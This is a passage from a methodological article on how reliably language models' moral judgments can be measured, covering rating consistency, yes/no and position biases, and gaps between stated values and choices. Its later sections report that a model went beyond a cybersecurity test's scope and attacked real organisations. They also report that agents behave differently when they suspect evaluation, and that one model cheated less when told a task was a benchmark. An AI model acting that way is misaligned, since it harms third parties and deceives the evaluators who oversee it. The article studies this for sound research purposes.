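With ten runs and five outcomes, W is S/1,000. If all ten rankings match, the rank totals are 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50, S is 1,000 and W is 1. Random rankings would give a W of about 0.1. The average Spearman correlation between two runs is (mW − 1)/(m − 1), so a W of 0.46 corresponds to an average correlation of (4.6 − 1)/9, or 0.40.

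| Model | Alpha | Implied correlation between runs (scores) | Mean W | Implied correlation between runs (rankings) | Lowest W for one text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.996 | 0.96 | 0.972 | 0.97 | 0.86 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.996 | 0.96 | 0.945 | 0.94 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4o | 0.989 | 0.90 | 0.931 | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.991 | 0.92 | 0.897 | 0.89 | 0.54 |
| o3-mini | 0.986 | 0.88 | 0.881 | 0.87 | 0.68 |
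| Phi-4 | 0.982 | 0.85 | 0.871 | 0.86 | 0.46 |

The lowest values are more informative than the averages. A model that always put the libertarian outcome last and shuffled the other four at random would have a W of about 0.55. Its W could not fall below 0.50, because the libertarian outcome's ranks would add up to 50 over ten runs and the other four totals would average 25, which makes S at least 500. In Phi-4's least consistent text, W was 0.46, so no outcome can have come last in all ten runs. This qualifies the paper's statement that all models consistently ranked libertarian outcomes last. Almost 90% of the low values came from medium and long texts, which make up two-thirds of the set.

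### A bias repeats too

A score depends on at least the model's judgment, the form of the question and random error. Running the same prompt again changes only the random error. Suppose a model would score the libertarian outcome 75, but scores whatever comes last in the list 14 points lower. If the prompt always lists that outcome last, ten runs might give it scores of 61, 60, 62 and so on. Alpha and W would both be high even though every run had the same bias.

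A temperature near 0 also pushes both statistics towards 1, whatever the model answers. Alpha does not change when all the scores in a run shift by the same amount, for example if the model scores every outcome ten points higher in that run than in the others.

### Earlier tests with reworded questions

Yuan, Murukannaiah and Singh (2024), in *Right vs. Right*, gave 20 models 1,730 dilemmas that set one value against another, such as truth against loyalty. They asked each model to choose between two actions, or to judge whether the first was better than the second, and repeated both questions with the actions swapped. All models ran at temperature 0.

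| Model | Same choice after swapping the actions | Same choice in all four forms |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 96.1% | 82.7% |
| Llama-3-70B | 91.7% | 77.7% |
| Qwen2-72B | 96.3% | 75.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 94.8% | 68.7% |

Four answers have more chances to disagree than two, so the second figure would be lower even if every change of form had the same effect. If each of Claude's answers independently differed from its usual choice 2% of the time, two answers would agree in 96.1% of dilemmas and four in about 92%. The change of question probably explains the rest of the drop to 82.7%. Yuan and colleagues then studied the models' values using only dilemmas with four matching answers, and found that they chose truth over loyalty 93% of the time. That selection removes accidental choices, but also dilemmas where a model has only a slight preference, so it can make the preference for truth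 look stronger than it is.

In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) found much less stability in dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should spare. Renaming the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" changed 19.8% of the answers from Llama-3.1-70B and 53% of those from the small Llama-2-7B. Llama-3.1-70B gave the same answer to all 16 forms of the prompt in 12.6% of scenarios, and the three smaller models did so in 1.3% or fewer. The models ran at a temperature of 0.6, so random sampling probably caused some of these changes. These models are now old, and their percentages are a poor guide to current ones.

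Oh and Demberg's most useful finding was a flaw in the design of an earlier experiment that they repeated. "Case 1" saved more people in 75% of the scenarios that varied the number of people, and it saved pets in 75% of those that set pets against humans. A model that always answered "Case 1" would therefore have appeared to favor both larger numbers and pets. When Oh and Demberg rebuilt the scenarios so that every feature appeared equally often in each position, several of the apparent preferences changed or disappeared.

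### Ratings that cancel the format

These studies show that answers change, but a changed answer alone doesn't show which part of the question caused it. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) tried to separate the causes. The experiment used 20 established dilemmas and ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models, some run at more than one reasoning setting, for a total of 23 configurations. These answered 1.35 million questions in total, each in a fresh conversation at temperature 1.

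Every dilemma has two courses of action. The cost-benefit course breaks a moral rule or harms someone for a greater good, and the other follows the rule. The main results cover 18 dilemmas and leave out two about veterinary medicine, which some models refused to answer.

Huang first measured each model's position with ratings. A typical question asks how morally acceptable a course is from 0, "totally unacceptable", to 10, "totally acceptable". The full set has 24 versions, made by combining

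- two scales (0 to 10 and 0 to 100),
- two anchor directions (the high end of the scale means acceptable or unacceptable),
- three wordings (whether the course is acceptable, whether it is right, and whether one should take it),
- two poles (the cost-benefit course or its complement).

Huang converts every rating to an acceptability between 0 and 1, then defines the model's stance as the average rating of the cost-benefit course minus the average rating of its complement. If these averages are 0.70 and 0.45, the stance is +0.25. The stance can range from −1 to +1, and 0 means that both courses received the same average rating.

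The subtraction cancels a general tendency to rate everything higher, because a model that adds 0.1 to every rating adds it to both courses. Reversing the anchors cancels a bias toward large numbers. If a model adds one point to every answer on the 0 to 10 scale, its acceptability ratings rise by 0.1 with the usual anchors and fall by 0.1 with the reversed ones.

The stances were fairly stable. After removing random error, the standard deviation between equivalent forms of the same dilemma averaged 0.10 to 0.21 depending on the configuration, with a median of 0.14. Stances across dilemmas spanned 1.35 to 1.98 units of the two-unit scale, so rewording seldom moved a dilemma from one end to the other.

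A spread of 0.14 is less reassuring when a study compares similar outcomes. With scores from 0 to 100, it means the difference between two scores can vary by 14 points, while the best four frameworks in O'Doherty's study had averages within about 7 points of each other. Averaging over dilemmas reduces the problem only if a given wording increases the difference in some dilemmas and decreases it in others.

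In the median configuration, random error accounted for only 9.8% of the variance between forms, and the forms themselves accounted for the rest. About 40% of the questions that Huang repeated received the same answer every time. The choice of "acceptable", "right" or "should" in the question had the largest effect, and using a scale of 0 to 10 instead of 0 to 100 made very little difference.

Some of the wording effect may come from slight differences in meaning among the three wordings. A model can rate two courses of action as about equally acceptable, which gives a difference near 0, and still answer without contradiction that people *should* take the first. The measured spread may therefore overstate how unstable the judgments are.

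A researcher with a limited budget should add more forms of the question before adding more repeats. Suppose the form adds an error with a standard deviation of 14 points to the gap between two scores, and random sampling adds 10, which is roughly what Huang's median figures imply. Ten runs of one form leave an error of √(14² + 10²/10), or about 14 points. Ten different forms, each run once, use the same number of prompts but leave an error of √((14² + 10²)/10), or about 5 points.

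### Separating the verdict from the word "yes"

Researchers often ask a yes/no question instead. A model could answer "yes" because it favours affirmative verdicts, the word "yes" or the first option listed, which is usually "yes". A single question can't distinguish these causes.

Huang therefore used pairs of questions that differ in one respect. In the simplest pair, one question asks whether the model approves of the cost-benefit course and the other whether it opposes it. Call the probability of supporting the course p₊ in the first question, where support means "yes", and p₋ in the second, where support means "no". Two quantities follow:

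z = p₊ + p₋ − 1 and b = p₊ − p₋.

The first estimates the stance and the second the bias towards "yes".

In the invented dilemma of the dry wells, suppose the cost-benefit course is to seize a private well to supply a hospital. A model answers "yes" in 30% of runs when asked whether it approves of the seizure, and "no" in 60% when asked whether it opposes it. The first result suggests opposition by 70 to 30, and the second suggests support by 60 to 40. Together they give z = 0.30 + 0.60 − 1 = −0.10, a slight leaning against the seizure, and b = 0.30 − 0.60 = −0.30, a clear tendency to answer "no".

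That bias could come from the word "no" or from its place at the end of the instruction "answer yes or no". To find out, the researcher repeats both questions with "no or yes". Suppose the bias changes from −0.30 to −0.10. Half the sum of the two biases, −0.20, is the part due to the word. Half the difference, (−0.30 − (−0.10))/2 = −0.10, is the part due to position. Its negative sign means that the model favours the option printed last.

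A bias towards affirming can still go unnoticed, because affirming always means saying "yes" in these questions and an equal bias against that word would cancel it out. Huang therefore replaced the words with labels, such as A for yes and B for no, and varied the verb, the meaning of the labels and their printed order independently, which takes eight questions. A consistent respondent affirms exactly half of them, since approving of a course of action means not opposing it. Huang calls the bias verdict attachment and calculates it as twice the share of affirmative answers, minus 1.

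### Large visible biases and a hidden one

The biases were often much larger than the spread of the ratings. In the table, the yes/no contrast is the bias measured with "yes" printed first. It equals the word part plus the position part, apart from rounding.

| Model and reasoning setting | Yes/no contrast | Word part | Position part | Verdict attachment (A/B labels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, off | −0.91 | −0.70 | −0.21 | +0.04 |
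| Claude Haiku 4.5, off | −0.74 | −0.40 | −0.33 | +0.03 |
| Claude Opus 5, off | −0.32 | −0.23 | −0.09 | +0.05 |
| Claude Opus 5, maximum | −0.04 | −0.06 | +0.02 | −0.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, off | +0.07 | +0.11 | −0.04 | +0.26 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, none | −0.08 | −0.03 | −0.05 | +0.42 |

A contrast of −0.91 means Sonnet 4.5 answered "no" about 95% of the time, whether the question asked if it approved or if it opposed. Its verdict attachment was near zero, so its answers depended mainly on the word "no" and on which option came last. This estimate is less certain than most because only 43% of its complete sets of yes/no questions had usable answers.

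GPT-5.6 Luna looks nearly unbiased in the ordinary test, but with neutral labels it affirmed about 71% of the time, which gives the attachment of +0.42 (95% interval 0.27 to 0.58). It often affirmed both that it approved of a course of action and that it opposed it. The bias ranged from +0.16 to +0.42 across all five sets of labels and all three reasoning settings. A researcher who relied on balanced yes/no questions would have rated Luna among the best models and Sonnet 4.5 as the worst.

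All 23 configurations had at least one bias whose interval excluded zero, but with so many comparisons, a few intervals would exclude zero by chance. Twenty still showed a bias after a correction for multiple comparisons and the removal of very small effects.

A small contrast doesn't always mean that a model resists the format. Huang models the probability of supporting the cost-benefit course as

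p± = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ ± m)/s)),

where θ is the stance from the ratings, m is the model's susceptibility to the format and s is how gradually its answers change as θ rises. Suppose m and s are both 0.2. In a dilemma with θ = 0, the two probabilities are 0.73 and 0.27, so the bias is 0.46. With θ = 0.8 they are 0.99 and 0.95, and the bias is only 0.04, although the model is just as susceptible.

A set of easy dilemmas can therefore hide a large bias. Gemini 3 Flash had a contrast of −0.03, but only three of the 18 dilemmas were close calls for it, and the fitted model suggests two large biases in opposite directions. GPT-5.4 mini without reasoning had 17 close calls and still showed almost no yes/no bias, which is much better evidence that the yes/no format doesn't bias it much, although it did have a verdict attachment of +0.22.

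### Does reasoning remove the bias?

Reasoning reduced the largest contrasts. With a reasoning budget, Sonnet 4.5's contrast went from −0.91 to −0.22 and Haiku 4.5's from −0.74 to −0.42. Maximum reasoning brought Opus 5's contrast close to zero.

Sonnet 4.6 and Luna each improved in only one respect. In Sonnet 4.6, maximum reasoning almost eliminated the position bias (from −0.13 to −0.02) but did not change the word bias. Luna's yes/no contrast stayed between −0.07 and −0.09 at every setting, while its verdict attachment fell from +0.42 to +0.32 and then +0.22 as reasoning increased. GPT-5.4 mini's contrast worsened from +0.01 without reasoning to +0.19 at the low setting, then partly recovered to +0.11 at the high one.

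Requesting reasoning also doesn't guarantee that a model will do any. At the low setting, Sonnet 5 produced no reasoning tokens in 99.1% of its answers. In one configuration, Sonnet 4.6 had a budget of 8,000 tokens and used a median of seven. Researchers who compare "reasoning" with "non-reasoning" models should report how much reasoning the models produced.

### Answers in the model's own words

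Huang also asked models to say in their own words what they would do, without giving them a scale, labels or answers to choose from. Two other models separately classified each reply as choosing the cost-benefit course, choosing the rule-following course or making no clear choice. Both found a clear choice in 97.5% of 23,035 replies. They gave the same classification 99.3% of the time, and one never classified a reply as cost-benefit when the other classified it as rule-following.

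For each of the 21 configurations with free-text answers, Huang compared the stances in those answers with the stances from the ratings, dilemma by dilemma. The median correlation was 0.87. The free-text stances agreed equally well with the stances from the paired questions. Asking for numbers can therefore produce much the same judgment as asking for a decision, as long as the researcher varies the anchors, wording and pole.

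This supports the use of morality scores, but it applies only partly to the usual study with five outcomes. Huang's models rated one course at a time, with reversed anchors and several wordings. A single prompt for five scores has none of these controls, and the order of its list can affect the scores. A correlation of 0.87 also doesn't establish that the distances match. All three methods used the same story and descriptions of the courses, so a description that made one course sound cruel would influence all of them and could even improve their agreement.

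### Are "approve" and "oppose" really opposites?

An undecided person can honestly answer "no" to both "Do you approve?" and "Do you oppose?". Sonnet 4.5's contrast of −0.91 might therefore reflect neutrality rather than a bias towards the word "no". Huang replies that models almost always take a side in free text, and that the bias shrinks sharply when arbitrary labels replace the words. The second reply is stronger, because at least one of the free-text prompts told the model that it had to decide. Neutrality also doesn't easily explain why Luna tends to answer "yes" to both questions.

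How a question is reversed matters more than this objection suggests. In a further test, Huang asked a full question about each course instead of changing the verb, so that "yes" supported the cost-benefit course in one question and the rule-following course in the other. Luna's verdict attachment shrank from +0.42 to +0.13 with A/B labels, and the new interval included zero. Its pull towards the word "no" grew from −0.03 to −0.29. The +0.42 is therefore a bias in answers to one kind of question, and the evidence doesn't support treating it as a general tendency to agree.

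The dilemmas also limit the results. They are well known, so they may have appeared in the models' training data, and 18 dilemmas are a small sample even with 1.35 million answers. Huang's simulations suggest that the reported 95% intervals contain the true value only about 90% of the time on average. In a test on ten new dilemmas, a prediction based on the first set came close to Haiku 4.5's average word bias (−0.44 predicted, −0.49 observed) but did poorly on individual dilemmas.

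### Asking again after days or weeks

Hosted models can also change while their names stay the same. Huang compared Sonnet 4.6's answers from June and August 2026, using matching questions with reasoning off. One measure of position bias roughly halved, from −0.176 to −0.091, while the yes/no contrast stayed at −0.273. Anthropic says in its documentation that it doesn't update the weights of an existing model, but the software around a model can change, and Huang couldn't identify the cause. Researchers who collect answers over several weeks should therefore repeat some of the early questions at the end.

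When given identical prompts again, Haiku 4.5 repeated its answer 97.5% of the time after about four weeks, and Sonnet 4.5 did so 98.8% of the time after two weeks. Luna repeated its answer only 85.6% of the time after three to fourteen days, though its average stance over all the dilemmas barely changed. Sonnet 4.5 was the most repeatable of the three but also the model with the largest yes/no bias.

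People also sometimes change their answers when a question is repeated. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked participants which of two patients should receive a kidney, and included the same six pairs of patients in ten sessions over two weeks. In the larger of two studies, which analyzed 52 participants, people made their usual choice more than 99% of the time when nearly everyone agreed, and 86% to 88% of the time in three controversial cases. Only five people never changed an answer to a repeated case.

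These percentages aren't directly comparable with the models' figures. Someone who makes their usual choice 86% of the time gives matching answers in two randomly chosen sessions only 76% of the time (0.86² + 0.14²). The researchers also switched the patients' sides and the order of their characteristics, so their figures combine repeatability with stability.

Inattention doesn't seem to explain the changes, because people took longer over their unusual answers than over their usual ones (13.7 seconds against 9.1 in one case). Boerstler and colleagues estimated how much weight each participant gave to characteristics such as the years of life a patient would gain and time on the waiting list, then used the weights to calculate how close each decision was. In the controversial cases, closer decisions were less stable (the difference in the patients' priority had a correlation of 0.43 with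 the stability of the choice). Models' yes/no biases are likewise largest near a tie.

The researchers also trained a separate statistical model on each session and compared the models' predictions for all possible pairs of patients. Models from two sessions with the same person agreed on about 80% of pairs, hardly more than the 73% for models of different people. But when the researchers generated the answers from a fixed rule, models from different sessions agreed on only 89% of pairs. Much of the apparent change in people's priorities therefore came from estimating them with just 60 questions. A study that infers a language model's priorities from a few dozen dilemmas is subject to the same error.

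## Checking the answers against choices in concrete situations

In the study by O'Doherty and colleagues, GPT-4.1 gave care outcomes an average score of 91.6 and DeepSeek-V3 an average of 89.7, so the two models seem to value care almost equally. *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* (Chiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) inferred the priorities of more than 20 models from their choices in dilemmas. Care ranked among the top three of 16 values for DeepSeek-V3, but only tenth for GPT-4.1.

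In one dilemma, an AI writing teacher told to grade only technique finds a coded cry for help about home life in a student's essay. DeepSeek-V3 chose to tell a human overseer, but GPT-4.1 did not. The results don't strictly conflict, because Chiu and colleagues define care as responding to needs and promoting wellbeing, while O'Doherty stresses empathy and particular relationships. But nobody could have predicted the difference from the morality scores.

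### One order from statements, another from choices

LitmusValues, a procedure by Chiu and colleagues, uses 16 values, such as truthfulness, privacy and creativity, drawn from principles that Anthropic and OpenAI published for their models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet expanded 1,040 short questions about AI risk into more than 10,000 dilemmas with two possible actions each, and the researchers sampled 3,000. Claude also listed the values that support each action. Human annotators checked 150 of the dilemmas and rated the values' support for the actions at 4.25 out of 5 on average.

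Each dilemma offers a model two actions, and its choice counts as a win for the values behind the chosen action over the values behind the other. In one dilemma, an AI monitor discovers that another AI is overstating the results of an experimental drug, and terminally ill children will die without the drug. Reporting the truth counts as a win for truthfulness over collaboration and protection. Elo, the chess rating system that Zhang's team applied to single acts, converts these wins and losses into ratings, which rank the values from 1 to 16.

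For the stated order, the researchers asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet to choose between two named values. Sixteen values form 240 pairs if each pair appears in both orders, and five wordings make 1,200 questions. Spearman's correlation then compares the two orders:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where d is the difference between a value's two ranks and n is the number of values. With 16 values, this simplifies to 1 − Σd²/680. The result was −0.115 for GPT-4o and −0.318 for Claude. Both models ranked privacy 14th in their statements and first in their choices. That difference of 13 ranks lowers ρ by 169/680, or 0.25, on its own.

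The negative correlations are only weak evidence of an inverse relationship. Correlations between unrelated rankings of 16 values would vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1/√15, or about 0.26, so both results are compatible with no relationship. Even so, they give no support for using a model's statements to predict its choices.

The order inferred from choices has problems too. Several values can support the same action, and choosing it counts as a win for all of them, even if only one influenced the choice. Many of the actions, such as deceiving an overseer or seeking power, are also risky. Actions that Claude linked to truthfulness were 0.22 times as likely as other actions to involve power seeking. If a model avoided risky actions, truthfulness would therefore tend to get a high rating even if truth had no effect on the model's choices. The order also depended on who was affected.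 Averaged over ten models, privacy ranked 5.9 places higher in situations affecting humans than in those affecting other AI systems.

Chiu and colleagues argue that a model's choices are more reliable than its statements because the choices gave more consistent rankings of values. On Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 means perfect agreement, Claude scored 0.762 for choices and 0.550 for statements, and GPT-4o scored 0.692 for choices and 0.629 for statements. But the scores for choices measure agreement across five settings, such as healthcare and education, while the scores for statements measure agreement across five wordings of the question. One wording asks which value the model acts on "in practice" and another asks which is more important to uphold, and an honest person could answer these differently.

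A comparison with HarmBench, which tests whether models resist harmful requests, is better evidence that the inferred order of values is related to how models behave. Across 28 models, those with higher ratings for privacy tended to be safer on HarmBench (a correlation of 0.51), and those with higher ratings for care tended to be less safe (−0.48). Six of the 16 values had statistically significant correlations, when chance alone would produce about one. Many of the models come from the same few developers, so the 28 results are not independent. Even so, the negative correlation for care is a reason not to treat a high priority on it as a sign of safety.

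### When a model may answer "it depends"

LitmusValues makes models choose one side of each dilemma. Mahajan and colleagues reused its values and dilemmas with 24 models, but in some conditions they also allowed neutral answers, such as "depends". They compared three combinations of conditions.

| Stated comparisons | Choices in dilemmas | Correlation between the two orders |
|---|---|---|
| Forced | Forced | Varies widely between models; about 0.2 for Llama 3.1 405B |
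| Neutral answers allowed | Forced | Markedly higher; about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| Neutral answers allowed | Neutral answers allowed | Near zero or negative for many models |

Depending on the model, 48.2% to 100% of stated comparisons were neutral. In the dilemmas, Llama models still picked an action most of the time, while Mistral's 8B models were nearly always neutral.

The models are the same in all three rows, so the change in correlation comes from the procedure. The researchers discarded neutral answers and ranked each value by the share of its remaining comparisons that it won. Each value appears in 150 of the 1,200 questions. Suppose a model has a clear preference in 60 of the questions about privacy and chooses privacy in 40 of them. It has no preference in the other 90, but when forced to answer, it picks privacy 27 times because of how the questions are worded. Privacy then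 wins 67 of 150 comparisons, or 45%. If the model can answer "depends" in those 90 questions, they are discarded and privacy wins 40 of 60, or 67%, so it rises in the ranking although the model's preferences are the same.

Mahajan and colleagues explain that the correlation is higher because neutral answers filter out weak preferences, and the strong ones that remain match the choices better. But discarding answers can distort a ranking, because each value's remaining comparisons may be against different opponents. Suppose the only clear answers about privacy are ten wins against creativity. Privacy then has a win rate of 100% and ranks above truthfulness, which won 110 of 140 comparisons against all kinds of values.

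When nearly all answers are neutral, too few remain to rank the values. The researchers excluded models with neutrality rates above 99%. At exactly 99%, only 12 of the 1,200 stated answers would be left, but ranking 16 values takes at least 15 comparisons. The correlations near zero in the last row may therefore reflect a shortage of answers more than a conflict between statements and choices.

For Llama, the 0.2 covers all its stated comparisons, including those where it stays neutral when allowed to, while the 0.7 covers only those where it takes a side without being forced. Neither number is the definitive measure of the gap between what Llama states and what it chooses, and a researcher who reports either should also report the neutrality rate. Comparing individual pairs would be clearer. For example, if a model states a priority for 50 of the 120 pairs of values and its choices agree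 with 40 of these, the researcher can report 80% agreement on 50 pairs and no stated priority on the other 70.

Among 16 models with published capability scores, more capable models had higher correlations when only the stated comparisons allowed neutral answers (0.58, p = 0.02), but there was no detectable relationship with capability when neutral answers were never allowed (−0.2, p = 0.47).

Mahajan and colleagues then put each model's stated order into its instructions and told it to follow that order strictly in the dilemmas. A few small models followed their stated order more closely than before, but many models, including all the Claude models, followed it less closely. This counts against the idea that the stated order guides a model's choices. It may also show that a list of 16 priorities is hard to apply when several values support each action. The researchers cite earlier work in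 which the same technique improved agreement by about 23% with three values but only 4% with six.

### General principles and particular cases

Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, compared general principles with particular cases. They wrote 23 general questions about moral dilemmas, risk, fairness and other subjects, and asked each in ten paraphrases. They then gave the models concrete cases that varied one detail at a time, such as the number of victims. Their measure of deviation is

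D = |P(A in the cases) − P(A in general)|,

where A is the principle that a model favours in general and P is how often it follows that principle. The average was 0.371 for GPT-4.1 and 0.355 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. For moral dilemmas alone, it was 0.241 and 0.423. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave neutral answers to about 84% of the general questions, even though they asked for a choice, so the researchers left it out of the comparison.

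In one example, GPT-4.1 agreed that it is morally acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five. It then chose to have a self-driving car swerve to spare five people when the car would hit one person, but not when it would hit two. Gu and colleagues count the second choice as a deviation from utilitarianism, but GPT-4.1 had only agreed to sacrificing one person. If the cases had one, two, three and four victims and a model swerved only in the first two, D would be 0.5 even though the model's choices didn't contradict its earlier answer.

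Comparisons of abstract values have the same problem. The question "Family or work?" doesn't specify what is at stake, as a concrete dilemma would. Someone who puts family above work may still miss a sister's birthday dinner for a job interview, because the dinner is a small part of family life and the interview could decide a career.

Some of the general questions are also about people rather than the model. One is whether people put physical attractiveness above financial success when they choose a partner. In the cases that follow, the model has to choose a partner as "Peter" or "Kate". Comparing these answers therefore means comparing the model's prediction about people with the choices it makes while playing a role.

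The researchers also calculated the Kullback-Leibler divergence, another measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities. It averaged 0.697 for GPT-4.1 and 0.424 for Gemini, which they interpret as a deeper change in GPT-4.1's internal reasoning. But both measures come from the same answers, and the divergence just gives more weight to shifts away from near-certainty. A change from 0.5 to 0.8 counts as 0.19, while an equal change from 0.9 to 0.6 counts as 0.31.

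### From written choices to observed actions

A choice in a written dilemma is still a verbal answer. Researchers can study behaviour more directly by observing agents, models that use software tools to carry out tasks.

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested the cybersecurity skills of Claude Mythos 5. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations and also questioned the model directly. Mythos 5 often went ahead with an attack even in situations where, when asked, it answered that this would harm real people, and a questionnaire would have recorded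 only that answer. Models from other companies showed similar behaviour.

It is less clear what this behaviour shows about the model's values, because Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of a simulation. It may have acted on a false belief rather than a low regard for harm. Researchers can infer a model's priorities from its actions only if they also know what it believed about the situation. Järviniemi and colleagues nevertheless advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment.

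Agents can also behave differently in tests than in ordinary use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models responded to a warning, a restriction or an obstacle in safety tests and in comparable real situations. All six had lower success rates in the tests, though one might have expected models to behave better when tested. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes combining fixed tests with monitoring during training and deployment, and with audits that actively look for bad behaviour.

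### When a model suspects a test

People often give survey answers that make them look good, for example by exaggerating how much they exercise. Psychologists call this socially desirable responding. Mahajan and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Salecha and others that found a similar bias in language models' survey answers.

A model may also recognise that it is taking a test. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) warned that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. In 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news summary of the findings.

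This figure measures how often the thought occurred but not whether it changed anything. Anthropic's audits used a stricter standard, counting transcripts in which the model internally treated the situation as a test and this seemed to shape a choice. The share was 43% for Mythos 5.2. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the blogger cheema (2026) objects that even this figure doesn't measure how much the behaviour changed or in which direction.

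*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) added one line to a task that tempts models to cheat, saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The cheating rate of Claude Fable 5.2 fell from 34% to 7%, while that of the earlier Fable 5.1 hardly changed (57% to 53%). peralice did this work in a few days, compared the models on a single task and calls the result tentative.

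Hsu and Arnesen found that telling agents they were being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling them what the evaluation was for changed their success rates substantially. The correct objective and an incorrect one had opposite effects. A model's beliefs about what a test measures may therefore affect its behavior more than its suspicion that it is being tested.

Hardly anyone outside research asks for five outcomes to be scored from 0 to 100, so a capable model can probably tell that such a prompt is a test. Its scores may then depend on what it thinks is being tested, though this doesn't mean that they are insincere or that the model is hiding a different set of true scores. For example, a model might score the care outcome far above the libertarian one if it assumes the test is about compassion, but score them closer together if it assumes the test is about political fairness.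 Researchers don't know the direction or size of this effect in advance, so they can't correct for it by adding or subtracting a fixed number of points.

Researchers can measure the effect of the stated purpose by varying it. Suppose the gap between the scores for care and libertarian outcomes is 35 points with no stated purpose, 38 when the prompt mentions a study of compassion, and 15 when it mentions a study of political fairness. The order would be the same in all three cases, but the size of the gap would depend heavily on the stated purpose.

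Researchers can also hide the question in an ordinary task. In the invented dilemma of the dry wells, a council clerk could ask the model for help choosing among the five plans. If the model scores the care outcome highest but recommends the utilitarian plan to the clerk, the score is a poor guide to its advice. Cost and legality can also influence a recommendation, so the clerk's request should state that all five plans are legal and affordable.

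### The right answer and the relevant reasons

A model might give good answers in tests and in ordinary use for reasons that have little to do with morality. *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (Haas, Bridgers and Manzini, *Nature*, 2026) distinguishes moral performance, the ability to produce morally appropriate outputs, from moral competence, the ability to produce them on the basis of morally relevant considerations.

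For example, suppose two models each score the care outcome 92. One responds to sick and frail people getting water, and the other to words such as "neighbours" and "look after". Their scores will match until a researcher writes an outcome in which neighbours lovingly bring water to people who already have plenty, while the hospital runs dry. The first model's score should then fall sharply, but the second's may stay near 92. Competence matters for prediction because a model that responds to the wrong features can fail in unfamiliar cases.

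*Discerning What Matters* (Kilov and colleagues, 2025) argues that a system that perfectly predicted people's answers to mathematical questions would repeat their mistakes, such as the belief that division always makes numbers smaller, and would not be competent at mathematics. By the same argument, the 0.97 correlation that Dillion's team reported between GPT-5's moral ratings and average human ratings can't show that GPT-5 is morally competent.

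Kilov's team also tested models on standard published scenarios, where GPT-4o scored significantly higher than non-expert people on four of five measures of competence. On new scenarios that buried the morally relevant facts among irrelevant details, several models did significantly worse than people. *Language Model Moral Competence*, which discusses these experiments, suggests that models have much less reasoning to do when a standard scenario points out what matters. A list of five outcomes, each written to express one framework, helps them even more. The models in these experiments are now old, so the results don't show how well current ones would do.

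A model's explanation of its score may leave out what changed the answer. In one of Gu's examples, GPT-4.1 chose the more attractive partner when it answered as Peter and the richer one when it answered as Kate, although Peter and Kate had the same looks and income. It explained Kate's choice by compatibility and never mentioned gender. Changing one consideration at a time and checking how the score changes gives better evidence than asking for an explanation.

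Haas and colleagues recommend both confirmatory and adversarial tests. In a scoring study, a confirmatory test could remove a reason for a high score and check that the score falls. An adversarial test could keep the sympathetic wording but make the outcome harmful. They also stress moral pluralism, which complicates any such study because people disagree about which of the five frameworks should come first. A researcher can't mark a model wrong for ranking the libertarian outcome last, but can check whether that outcome's score changes with facts that matter to libertarians. For example, if the owners had acquired the wells by fraud, the outcome that lets them sell the water should score lower than before.
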